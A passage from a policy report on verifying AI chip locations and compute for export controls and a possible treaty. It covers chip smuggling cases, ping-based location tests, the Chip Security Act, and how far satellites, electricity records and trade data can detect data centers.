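If the allegations are true, the scheme defeated both kinds of check. The orders named a false buyer, and an inspector who opened the crates might have found replica servers that matched the paperwork. Prosecutors say servers worth more than $510 million reached China within weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records that May, and the site check came a month later.

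### How many chips smugglers have taken

Nobody has a reliable total for the chips smuggled into China in 2024 or 2025. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that smuggling networks had moved "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of blocked chips into the country. It attributed the estimate to experts but did not explain their method. Scher and colleagues' range of 100,000 to a million H100s is no more precise.

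The highest estimate comes from Culper Research, a short seller. Zitron (2026) reports in *The Hater's Guide To Megaspeed* that Culper claimed smuggling may account for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 (roughly calendar 2025), or over $43 billion. At about $34,000 a chip, the average in Megaspeed's import records, $43 billion would mean about 1.3 million chips. This estimate deserves little weight because Culper profits if Nvidia's share price falls.

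Court cases give a firmer but much lower number. By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over chips worth billions of dollars. The Super Micro case alone involves about $2.5 billion of technology, or roughly 74,000 chips at the same price, and somewhat fewer if the servers' other parts made up much of the cost. If prosecutors prove their case, that would be close to a minimum for one network, but it would exclude any smugglers they have not found.

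Comparing imports with installed chips can give an ambiguous result, as the Megaspeed case shows. The 60,000 or more Blackwell chips that Nvidia's teams did not see in data centers are more than half of Scher and colleagues' low estimate for all smuggling. An analyst who counted them as smuggled would get a very different total from one who believed Nvidia about the warehouses.

Monitoring a treaty that included China would require knowing where each of these chips is now, but not how it got there. Owners who had bought chips illegally would still have a reason not to declare them, since reporting a serial number could expose the supplier. An amnesty for past smuggling would remove much of that reason, but the US government would have to give up some of its prosecutions.

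## Asking a chip where it is: ping tests and the Chip Security Act

Much of the doubt over Megaspeed's hardware would have disappeared if it had been possible to check roughly where each chip was. Most proposals for location verification now rely on a ping test, which times how long a chip takes to answer a message sent over the internet. The US Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips, and Congress was preparing to vote on it in December 2026.

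### Timing the reply

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks that the signature came from that chip and measures how long the reply took. The number has to be random because the chip's owner could otherwise prepare the signed reply in advance and send it from a different place.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

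The chip is usually much closer than this limit. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment slows signals down, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays make the chip seem farther away than it is, so the server can repeat the test and keep only the fastest reply. If five replies take 14, 11, 10, 19 and 12 milliseconds, the server uses the 10-millisecond reply, and the limit is still 1,000 km.

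A chip's owner can delay its reply to a ping but can't make the reply travel faster than light. A delay only widens the area where the chip might be, which would give inspectors a reason to look closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that ping tests would be harder to fake than GPS. They are much less precise than GPS, but the institute considered them precise enough for export controls.

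The 1,000 km limit assumes that the signal went through fiber. Radio travels at about 300,000 km per second, so if the owner could build a radio link, a chip that replied in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away. Southern China is about 2,000 km from Singapore at the nearest point, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China either way. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in Hanoi, because the border is less than 150 km away. The chip would have to answer a server in the same city within about 1.4 milliseconds, or less if the owner might have a radio link.

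Using several servers narrows the area. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur. It answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, so it is within 500 km of Singapore, and it answers a server in Penang in 4 milliseconds, so it is within 400 km of Penang. The two cities are about 600 km apart. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area about 300 km wide and 670 km long that includes Kuala Lumpur. A third server to one side would shorten this area.

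GPS would give a far more exact position than a ping test, but its signals are easy to fake and, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, too weak to get through the walls of a data center. A GPS receiver also works out its own position, so a distant inspector has to trust whatever it reports, whereas in a ping test the inspector's server does the timing.

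### CSET's comparison of methods

The most thorough comparison of methods is a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of location check on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* The table splits their fifth category, geolocation, into its three main types.

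| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit and examine the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to the inspectors | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | The owner's software keeps track of the chips | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | The chip's position comes from satellite signals | No |
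| Geolocation by network | Nearby networks suggest where the chip is | No |
| Geolocation by ping | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Yes |

Every method that failed was too insecure, and some were also too inaccurate or gave results that were too hard to verify.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two methods that passed would cost and how many diverted chips each could be expected to detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections, which Feldgoise considers especially useful for following up on suspicious results.

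Pings did so well partly because they cost so little. A site visit might cost several thousand dollars, while one more ping costs almost nothing. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since $1 million would pay for only 40 such servers for a year. Renting existing servers could close some of the gap, and a demonstration on H100s used Google's cloud. But even $12.5 million a year, spread over the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, is only about 62 cents a chip each year.

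CSET's result also depends on whom the inspectors are trying to catch. If an owner could fake every reply, pings would find nothing, and inspections that found even one diverted chip would do better per dollar. Inspections never did better in the simulations, so none of the scenarios can have included an owner who could defeat pings completely but not inspections. It is reasonable to assume that most smugglers couldn't do this, but less safe to assume the same of a government.

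Feldgoise says that pings have "serious limitations" and does not expect any method to stop smuggling completely. Pings would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but how much smuggling the extra cost would deter is "unknowable", in part because nobody knows how much smuggling there is. One estimate Tavenner cites is more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025.

### Stolen keys, silent chips and long gaps

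A valid signature shows only that something near the server has the chip's key. If an owner extracted the key, another machine could answer from the declared location while the chip worked elsewhere. Extracting the key would take skill and physical access to the chip. An ordinary smuggler probably couldn't do it, but a government would have the laboratories and the time.

A chip can respond to a ping only when it has power and a network connection. Chips on a ship, in a warehouse, or in a military data center with no internet link can't respond, so a missing response doesn't by itself prove diversion. In the Megaspeed case, pings could not have distinguished tens of thousands of boxed chips in Malaysia from tens of thousands running offline in China. But they would have shown within days that the chips were not responding, months before customs records revealed the gap, and inspectors could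 then have asked to see the boxes.

Ordinary faults would also stop some chips from answering. If maintenance or network problems affected one in a thousand of the 20.2 million registered chips on a given day, that would produce about 20,000 alerts, far too many for BIS, which makes about 1,500 checks a year. Inspectors would need rules for which alerts to pursue, such as when hundreds of chips at one site stop answering at the same time and still haven't answered a week later.

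If checks are far apart, an owner can use the chips elsewhere and return them before the next check. A quarterly test might miss a month-long training run on 10,000 H100s. A daily test would give inspectors some warning even of a one-day run, because moving and reinstalling 10,000 chips takes much longer than a day. Daily tests cost little more than quarterly ones, whereas daily visits would be impractical.

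Pings would also have missed Megaspeed's rentals to Chinese customers, since a chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the same objection and argues that tracking chips in real time is infeasible at scale because it would take vast infrastructure and reliable cooperation between countries. A ping test needs less, since a few hundred servers can time chips' replies without following their every movement.

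### Recognizing a chip without its key

One response to stolen keys is to recognize the chip itself. Manufacturing leaves small differences even between chips of the same design, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose using them as a hardware fingerprint in place of the key. These fingerprints identify the chip, unlike those in Shavit's design, which identify a model's weights. Tee and Happel's proof of concept recognized previously measured chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests.

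That is a promising start, but a small test can't show how often the method would fail on millions of chips. If 100 trials produced no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Even one mistake in 10,000 would produce about 2,000 wrong results each time inspectors checked the world's 20 million frontier chips. Checking a chip's identity is at least easier than picking it out from all the others, because the register would list which chip should be answering and the server would compare the reply with only that chip's stored fingerprint.

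For the method to work, someone would have to measure every chip before delivery, and the fingerprint would have to stay recognizable after years of heat and heavy use. An adversary would also study how to imitate it. Physical differences are probably harder to copy than a key, which is only a string of digits, but researchers need to test this against people who are trying to cheat.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

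Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would have required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as regular check-ins with a server, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location verification.

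The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found that it gave the Commerce Department much more time than the original did.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
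| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms if they prove appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore not reach new chips until about four years after the act became law. Rehman assumes that pressure from industry caused the delays. The one-year deadline for basic mechanisms looks realistic, since Avellar and Grunewald drew up a set of checks that they thought the government could introduce in about a year.

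The committee's version would let Commerce choose among several kinds of mechanism, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and does not require pings. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for them. Commerce's choice of mechanism could matter even more than the timing of inspections. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the options also include attestations, in which companies vouch for where their chips are. In the smuggling cases prosecutors have brought, the alleged deception consisted largely of false paperwork, and attestations could be falsified too.

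The wording loosened again that summer. The committee's version said Commerce's final rule "includes" a duty to report chips that fail a check. An amendment text dated 28 June, from the House Rules Committee (2026), says the rule "may include" one. Without that duty, a company could learn that 500 of its chips had stopped responding to checks and not have to tell the government. The amendment also provides for flexibility for countries whose privacy or data laws conflict with the checks.

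In July, Senate leaders planned to add the act and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). This improved the act's chances, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. He agreed on 3 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

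The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defense bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) identifies the measure as the Chip Security Act and reports that the bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers still to come. Neither report says whether the one-year deadline survived the negotiations. If it did, Commerce would have until about the end of 2027.

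### Industry's objections and Nvidia's private answer

Chip companies have opposed the act since it appeared. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "burdensome" in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They wanted a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

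Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's own staff told him something different. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026, in an interview that Newsroom America summarized, that Nvidia representatives had said of the idea in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

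Other evidence supports Foster's recollection of the private conversation, which would be weak evidence alone because he wants the bill to pass. In Reuters' 2025 article *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, independent experts said that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, quotes Nvidia as saying that software for verifying location is "technically feasible to develop", and points to working prototypes on H100s. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips were in.

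The trade groups and Foster may partly be answering different questions. Foster asked whether Nvidia could make its chips answer a ping, and there is strong evidence that it could. The companies also doubt that the system would work across millions of chips in dozens of countries, with owners trying to cheat, and no prototype has shown that it would. Critics of the original 180-day deadline argued that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. But the secret key is already in the chip, so pings would mainly need new firmware and servers. IAPS thought that work could take as little as six months.

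The companies' demand for more proof is harder to defend. According to the Action Fund, the trade groups want someone to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the act takes effect, which nobody can do without deploying it. Commerce could start with one chip model in a few countries, publish how often chips fail the test even though they are where their owners say they are, and pay outside teams to try to cheat the test. CSET's proposal to let companies initially use any method that meets its four criteria would also allow such a trial.

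The companies' commercial worry may be more serious. Foreign customers who distrust a chip that reports its location to Washington could buy from a Chinese company such as Huawei instead. In 2025 Huawei was far behind in quality and scale, so few customers had a good alternative, but more will have one if Chinese chips improve.

### A chip that reports to a rival

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. Under a treaty, it would be useful even if sales to China were legal, because each government would want to know whether the other's chips were still where it had declared them. But confirming this would be harder than checking for export violations, and the governments relying on the test would have more reason to distrust it.

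In 2025, after American proposals to track Nvidia's chips, Chinese authorities raised questions about the chips' security. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no "kill switches" or backdoors and argued against building them in. Transformer points out that a ping test needs neither, and that it would not reveal the chip's exact location or the data it is processing. When senators moved to attach the three bills to the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing called the new restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

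A Chinese official could accept Transformer's description of pings and still worry about later firmware updates. Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the license before it could connect. If the American government controlled those licenses, it could withhold them during a crisis. So there is some basis for suspecting that location checks are a step toward remote control, even though the Chip Security Act does not call for remote control.

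The current bill is also one-sided. The March version covers only chips exported to other countries or transferred within them, so a chip in a Texas data center would never have to respond to a ping. China would be unlikely to accept this in a treaty. Its experts would want to time replies from chips in the United States too, and a Chinese-run test of those chips would raise the same fears in Washington.

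Governments could reduce this distrust by running the servers jointly. Each server would need only the chip's identity and the delay, and both sides could examine its software. They could also agree that experts from both countries must approve any new firmware for the location test before the chips accept it. Neither step would help much at secret military sites, where even an approximate location and a count of chips might reveal too much.

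Under export controls, the American government relies on an American company to put a secret key in each chip, and the company has little reason to help smugglers. Under a treaty, though, China would have to trust that nobody in the United States had kept copies of the keys. Anyone with a copy could make a chip appear to be in Texas when it was somewhere else. The United States would have the same doubt about chips made in China. Inspectors from both sides could watch the factory create the keys, or measure the chips' hardware fingerprints themselves if that method proves reliable.

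Distance limits are also less informative when both countries may lawfully own the chips. A smuggling investigator mostly needs to know that a chip is not in China, and a limit of 1,000 km can be enough for that. A treaty inspector needs to know whether a chip in Shanghai is still in the declared building or in a hidden one across the city. Inspectors would have to put a trusted server inside the data center to check this. A reply within 0.1 milliseconds would place the chip within 10 km of the server. Narrowing this to 1 km would require a reply within 0.01 milliseconds, which is probably less time than the chip needs to sign its reply.

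Inspectors who are allowed to install a server could also install cameras and seals, which show more directly whether a chip has left its rack. Pings would still help at large sites by showing each day which of the 100,000 chips had not answered, so that inspectors could focus their visits on those. Pings would not reveal chips that a government had never registered. Finding those requires looking for the buildings that house them.

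## Finding data centers from space

Anyone hiding many AI chips has to put them in a building, bring in electricity and get rid of the heat. Satellites can photograph that building without the host country's permission, and several arms control treaties forbid the parties to interfere with such satellites. Researchers outside government now use commercial images to estimate how many chips a data center holds. So far they have mostly studied sites already announced or reported.

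### What a satellite can see

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data center usually needs cooling equipment outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: this cooling equipment, a row of backup generators, and a substation, where power arrives from the grid. Analysts identify the cooling equipment by its rectangular units with fans on top, which sit on the roof or beside the building. American substations are usually open gray lots, while Chinese ones are often inside a building with cables coming out.

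Construction is easier to spot than operation. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Over that period, images can show cleared land, foundations, steel frames and roofs. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

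Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite have a resolution of about 10 meters, enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the federation. Even at the lowest price, buying images of all of China once would cost more than $140 million, not including the cost of examining them.

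Heat could provide further evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. In March 2026 the imaging company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The federation expects the satellite to detect heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but leaves testing this to later research.

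Satellite images do not show which chips are inside a data center, what they are computing or who is renting them, so analysts have to infer what they can from the outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* does this for a campus in Inner Mongolia. A satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears in the picture. Epoch AI used such smears to conclude that the first building was running in June 2025. In March 2026 it saw water vapor above some of the cooling towers. It also judged that one zone had too little cooling for AI work. Cooling equipment seems to help distinguish AI data centers from others when the AI buildings run much hotter than their neighbors, although Scher and Thiergart had thought satellites were unlikely to be able to tell them apart.

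### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates the power of a site's computing equipment, its IT power, from the cooling. Its model draws on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features such as the number and size of its fans. The calculation is:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), and a permit for the site implies almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch AI assumes that a Google building's total power at peak is about 1.2 times its IT power, and that its cooling capacity lies between its IT power and its total power. The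 building's IT power should therefore be between about 175 and 210 MW.

A second calculation turns power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for servers and networks)

An H100 draws about 700 watts. Epoch AI's general overhead factor of 1.74 raises this to about 1.2 kilowatts, so 10 MW would run about 8,200 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) allows 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which would reduce the number to about 6,700. The common rule that 10 MW supports 10,000 H100-equivalents is therefore too high for the H100 itself, but newer chips do more computation per watt. The table applies the same calculation to Epoch AI's estimates for five sites.

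| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 12,400 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 11,800 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 237 | 199,000 | 8,400 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 7,900 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | 4,800 |

These ratios show how much the chip type matters. An analyst who applied the 10,000 rule to Horinger would expect 170,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate. The ratios are not independent measurements, however, because Epoch AI often infers the chip type from what it knows about the owner's purchases.

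The power estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if the estimate is 100 MW, the true value is usually between 71 and 140 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a data center of that size.

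### Epoch AI's catalogue

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from news reports, company announcements, databases or social media before it looks at images. For example, after The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, analysts searched Madison County, found a large area of cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

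By late November 2026 the catalogue covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. On 3 December Epoch AI estimated that the catalogue included 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten had used an earlier figure of 15 percent.

This is rapid progress, but the number of chips outside the catalogue may not have fallen. At 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the 99 sites would hold almost 16 million. If that is 46 percent of the total, about 18 million are elsewhere. When the catalogue covered 15 percent of 20.2 million, about 17 million were elsewhere. The comparison is very rough because the coverage range is wide, but growth in the world's stock of chips can offset better searching.

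Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits online. A permit can give the address, the number of buildings and the capacity of each generator. A state hiding a data center would publish none of this. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 MW, although satellite detection supposedly begins to fail only at 10 MW.

Public records can still reveal a lot about data centers abroad. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) compiled a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. Those companies could tell the US government what they run abroad, which would leave fewer buildings to investigate.

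### Checking claims at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists tested how well satellite images could verify companies' announcements. In October 2024 the developer Khazna said it had broken ground on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 planned halls of 5 MW each. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground, so this claim was accurate.

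On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but images showed unfinished foundations on 3 April and continuing foundation work in late May and June. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also first promised to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to finish only an initial phase, and not until December 2026.

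Khazna was exaggerating its progress, whereas a treaty violator would probably understate it. Images can expose either, provided the analyst knows where to look.

The second study looked at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, which has about 200,000 chips. The local utility had labeled one substation as 8 MW and another as 150 MW. A third looked about as large as the second, so the federation inferred another 150 MW. The total roughly matched the utility's figure of 300 MW for the whole site. The substations considerably narrowed the estimate from Epoch AI's cooling method, which was about 200 to 500 MW, or 133,000 to 333,000 chips at 1.5 kW per chip.

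Images also exposed a breach of the rules at Colossus. xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines, but local opponents got a plane over Memphis in April 2025, and photographs taken from it showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A government hiding a data center could prevent such flights by closing its airspace.

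The federation study's author had helped annotate Epoch AI's images, including those of Colossus, so agreement between the study and Epoch AI's catalogue is weaker confirmation than agreement between fully independent teams would be.

### The test behind the 10 MW limit

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier to detect data centers in satellite pictures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every test site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). They use this result to estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers only above about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

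The 10 MW threshold rests on a single analysis of public data. The test shows that detection is possible above 10 MW, but it is weak evidence that detection is impossible below that. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. No test sites fell between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also do better, since they have sharper images and more analysts.

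The limit could also be too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten report how many real data centers the classifier found, but not how often it flagged ordinary buildings. If a search covered a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check, whereas the draft treaty allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can always find even 50 to 100 MW data centers without knowing their location, because the buildings can look too generic. It calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present". Clymer's result is compatible with this view, since recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a country for one.

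### Where the remaining chips are

Another way to set an upper limit on how much could be hidden is to subtract the chips with known owners from the world's total stock. Koopmanschap and Barten did this with Epoch AI's figures.

| Part of the stock | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China, without named owners | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other or unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |
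| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

The units are probably H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips could be quite different.

Few of the chips without named owners are likely to be in secret sites. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the "other" owners include smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and businesses that run their own chips. CoreWeave, the largest of these cloud companies, had 850 MW of active data centers. At 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, it alone could account for up to a quarter of the 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the roughly one million that would remain untraced as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden site.

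A data center with a million H100-equivalents would be about the size of Stargate Abilene. By Epoch AI's cost model, a site with a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build. It is hard to imagine anyone hiding such a site, and the missing million is more likely spread among many owners who have nothing to hide. Still, knowing that at most a million could be hidden offers little reassurance, because a million H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours at the speed assumed earlier.

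The bound also depends on an accurate total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent ranges that mostly extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. A 5 percent error in the world total would be a million H100-equivalents, as many as the supposed remainder.

A more serious problem for a treaty is that knowing who owns chips does not reveal where they are. A government could run a hidden site with chips that belong, on paper, to a well-known national company. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity to Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, and a Chinese inspector would want to know which buildings those chips are in. American inspectors would want to know the same about the 1.12 million chips attributed to China, as well as smuggled chips, which Epoch AI counts separately.

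Some chips are not in any data center yet. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, because installation takes time. The other four million were mostly in factories, trucks, warehouses or unfinished buildings. They cannot be found with satellites, but they might be traced through delivery records.

### How small a site can be

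Koopmanschap and Barten also asked how the outward signs of smaller data centers differ from those of larger ones. The table combines their findings with the time each site would need to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling seen from above | If nobody hides it | If someone hides it | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible | 3 days |
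| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly detectable | May escape | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | Hard to distinguish | Likely to escape | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Not detectable | Not detectable | 8 years |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of tall towers beside a small building would stand out.

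Data centers with 1,000 H100-equivalents tend to use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on hotels, supermarkets and offices. A container holding 100 of them needs only cooling units like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Sharper satellite images would not help much in telling these sites apart from ordinary buildings, because the cooling equipment is the same.

Even large sites do not always have obvious cooling equipment. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon building has no visible fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon was not trying to hide these buildings, and Epoch AI could recognize them in other ways. A state could copy the design, though perhaps not for long, because Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

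Satellites are therefore poorly suited to monitoring the draft treaty, because the smallest site they can reliably detect is more than 600 times the treaty's 16-H100 limit. They would work much better for a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, unless a state could split the training among sites with fewer than 10,000 H100s each.

### Underground and underwater

A state could hide a data center inside a factory that already has cooling towers and a substation. It could also build underground, but would still have to dig, remove the earth and release the heat somewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten note that vibration sensors can pick up machinery underground. The sensors have to be near the site, though, so they can only be used to check a site already under suspicion, and an operator could dampen the vibrations.

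Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Such a site would need 150 to 200 MW, which existing undersea cables could easily supply, and the water would cool it. But existing underwater data centers are much smaller. Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, drew only 0.24 MW. With modules of about 1 MW, the size one company advertises, a state would need at least 150 of them.

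Maintenance would be the hardest part. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a training run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians can reseat a cable or clean a connector on land, but not inside a sealed module. The state would need many spare chips and connections, and the training would take much longer.

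Satellites would be unlikely to detect the heat from an underwater data center unless the water was shallow and calm. Underwater microphones might do slightly better, though it would be hard to tell what was making the noise. Detection would be most likely during construction. Building the underwater modules takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can do, and only 20 to 30 ships may be suitable for laying the power cables. Most of these ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, though a government could order its ships to switch them off. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites less likely than underground or disguised ones.

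### Electricity records

A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utility records show this pattern even when the building looks ordinary from above. Scher and colleagues add that governments could share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive.

At 10 MW the search is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of that size or larger worldwide, though it probably leaves out some in China. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also have steady loads. In the United States alone, the government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average mine's 75 MW could power about 75,000 H100-equivalents. A mine would be a good disguise for a data center because neighbors and the utility would already expect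 a constant load. Inspectors would need to visit such places even if their electricity use had a lawful explanation.

A 0.1 MW load could belong to any of millions of businesses with refrigerators or equipment that runs all night. A larger site can avoid the utility by generating its own power. Many legitimate data centers now do this, so a private power plant beside a large building is becoming less suspicious. Turbines and fuel deliveries may still be visible from above.

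### Suppliers, money and people

Trade records are more useful for finding owners than buildings, as the Megaspeed case showed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, proposes collecting information from the companies that supply the specialized equipment that data centers need besides chips. An order for several large chillers and transformers at an address with no declared factory or data center would give analysts a place to look. A state that makes its own equipment could keep these orders secret.

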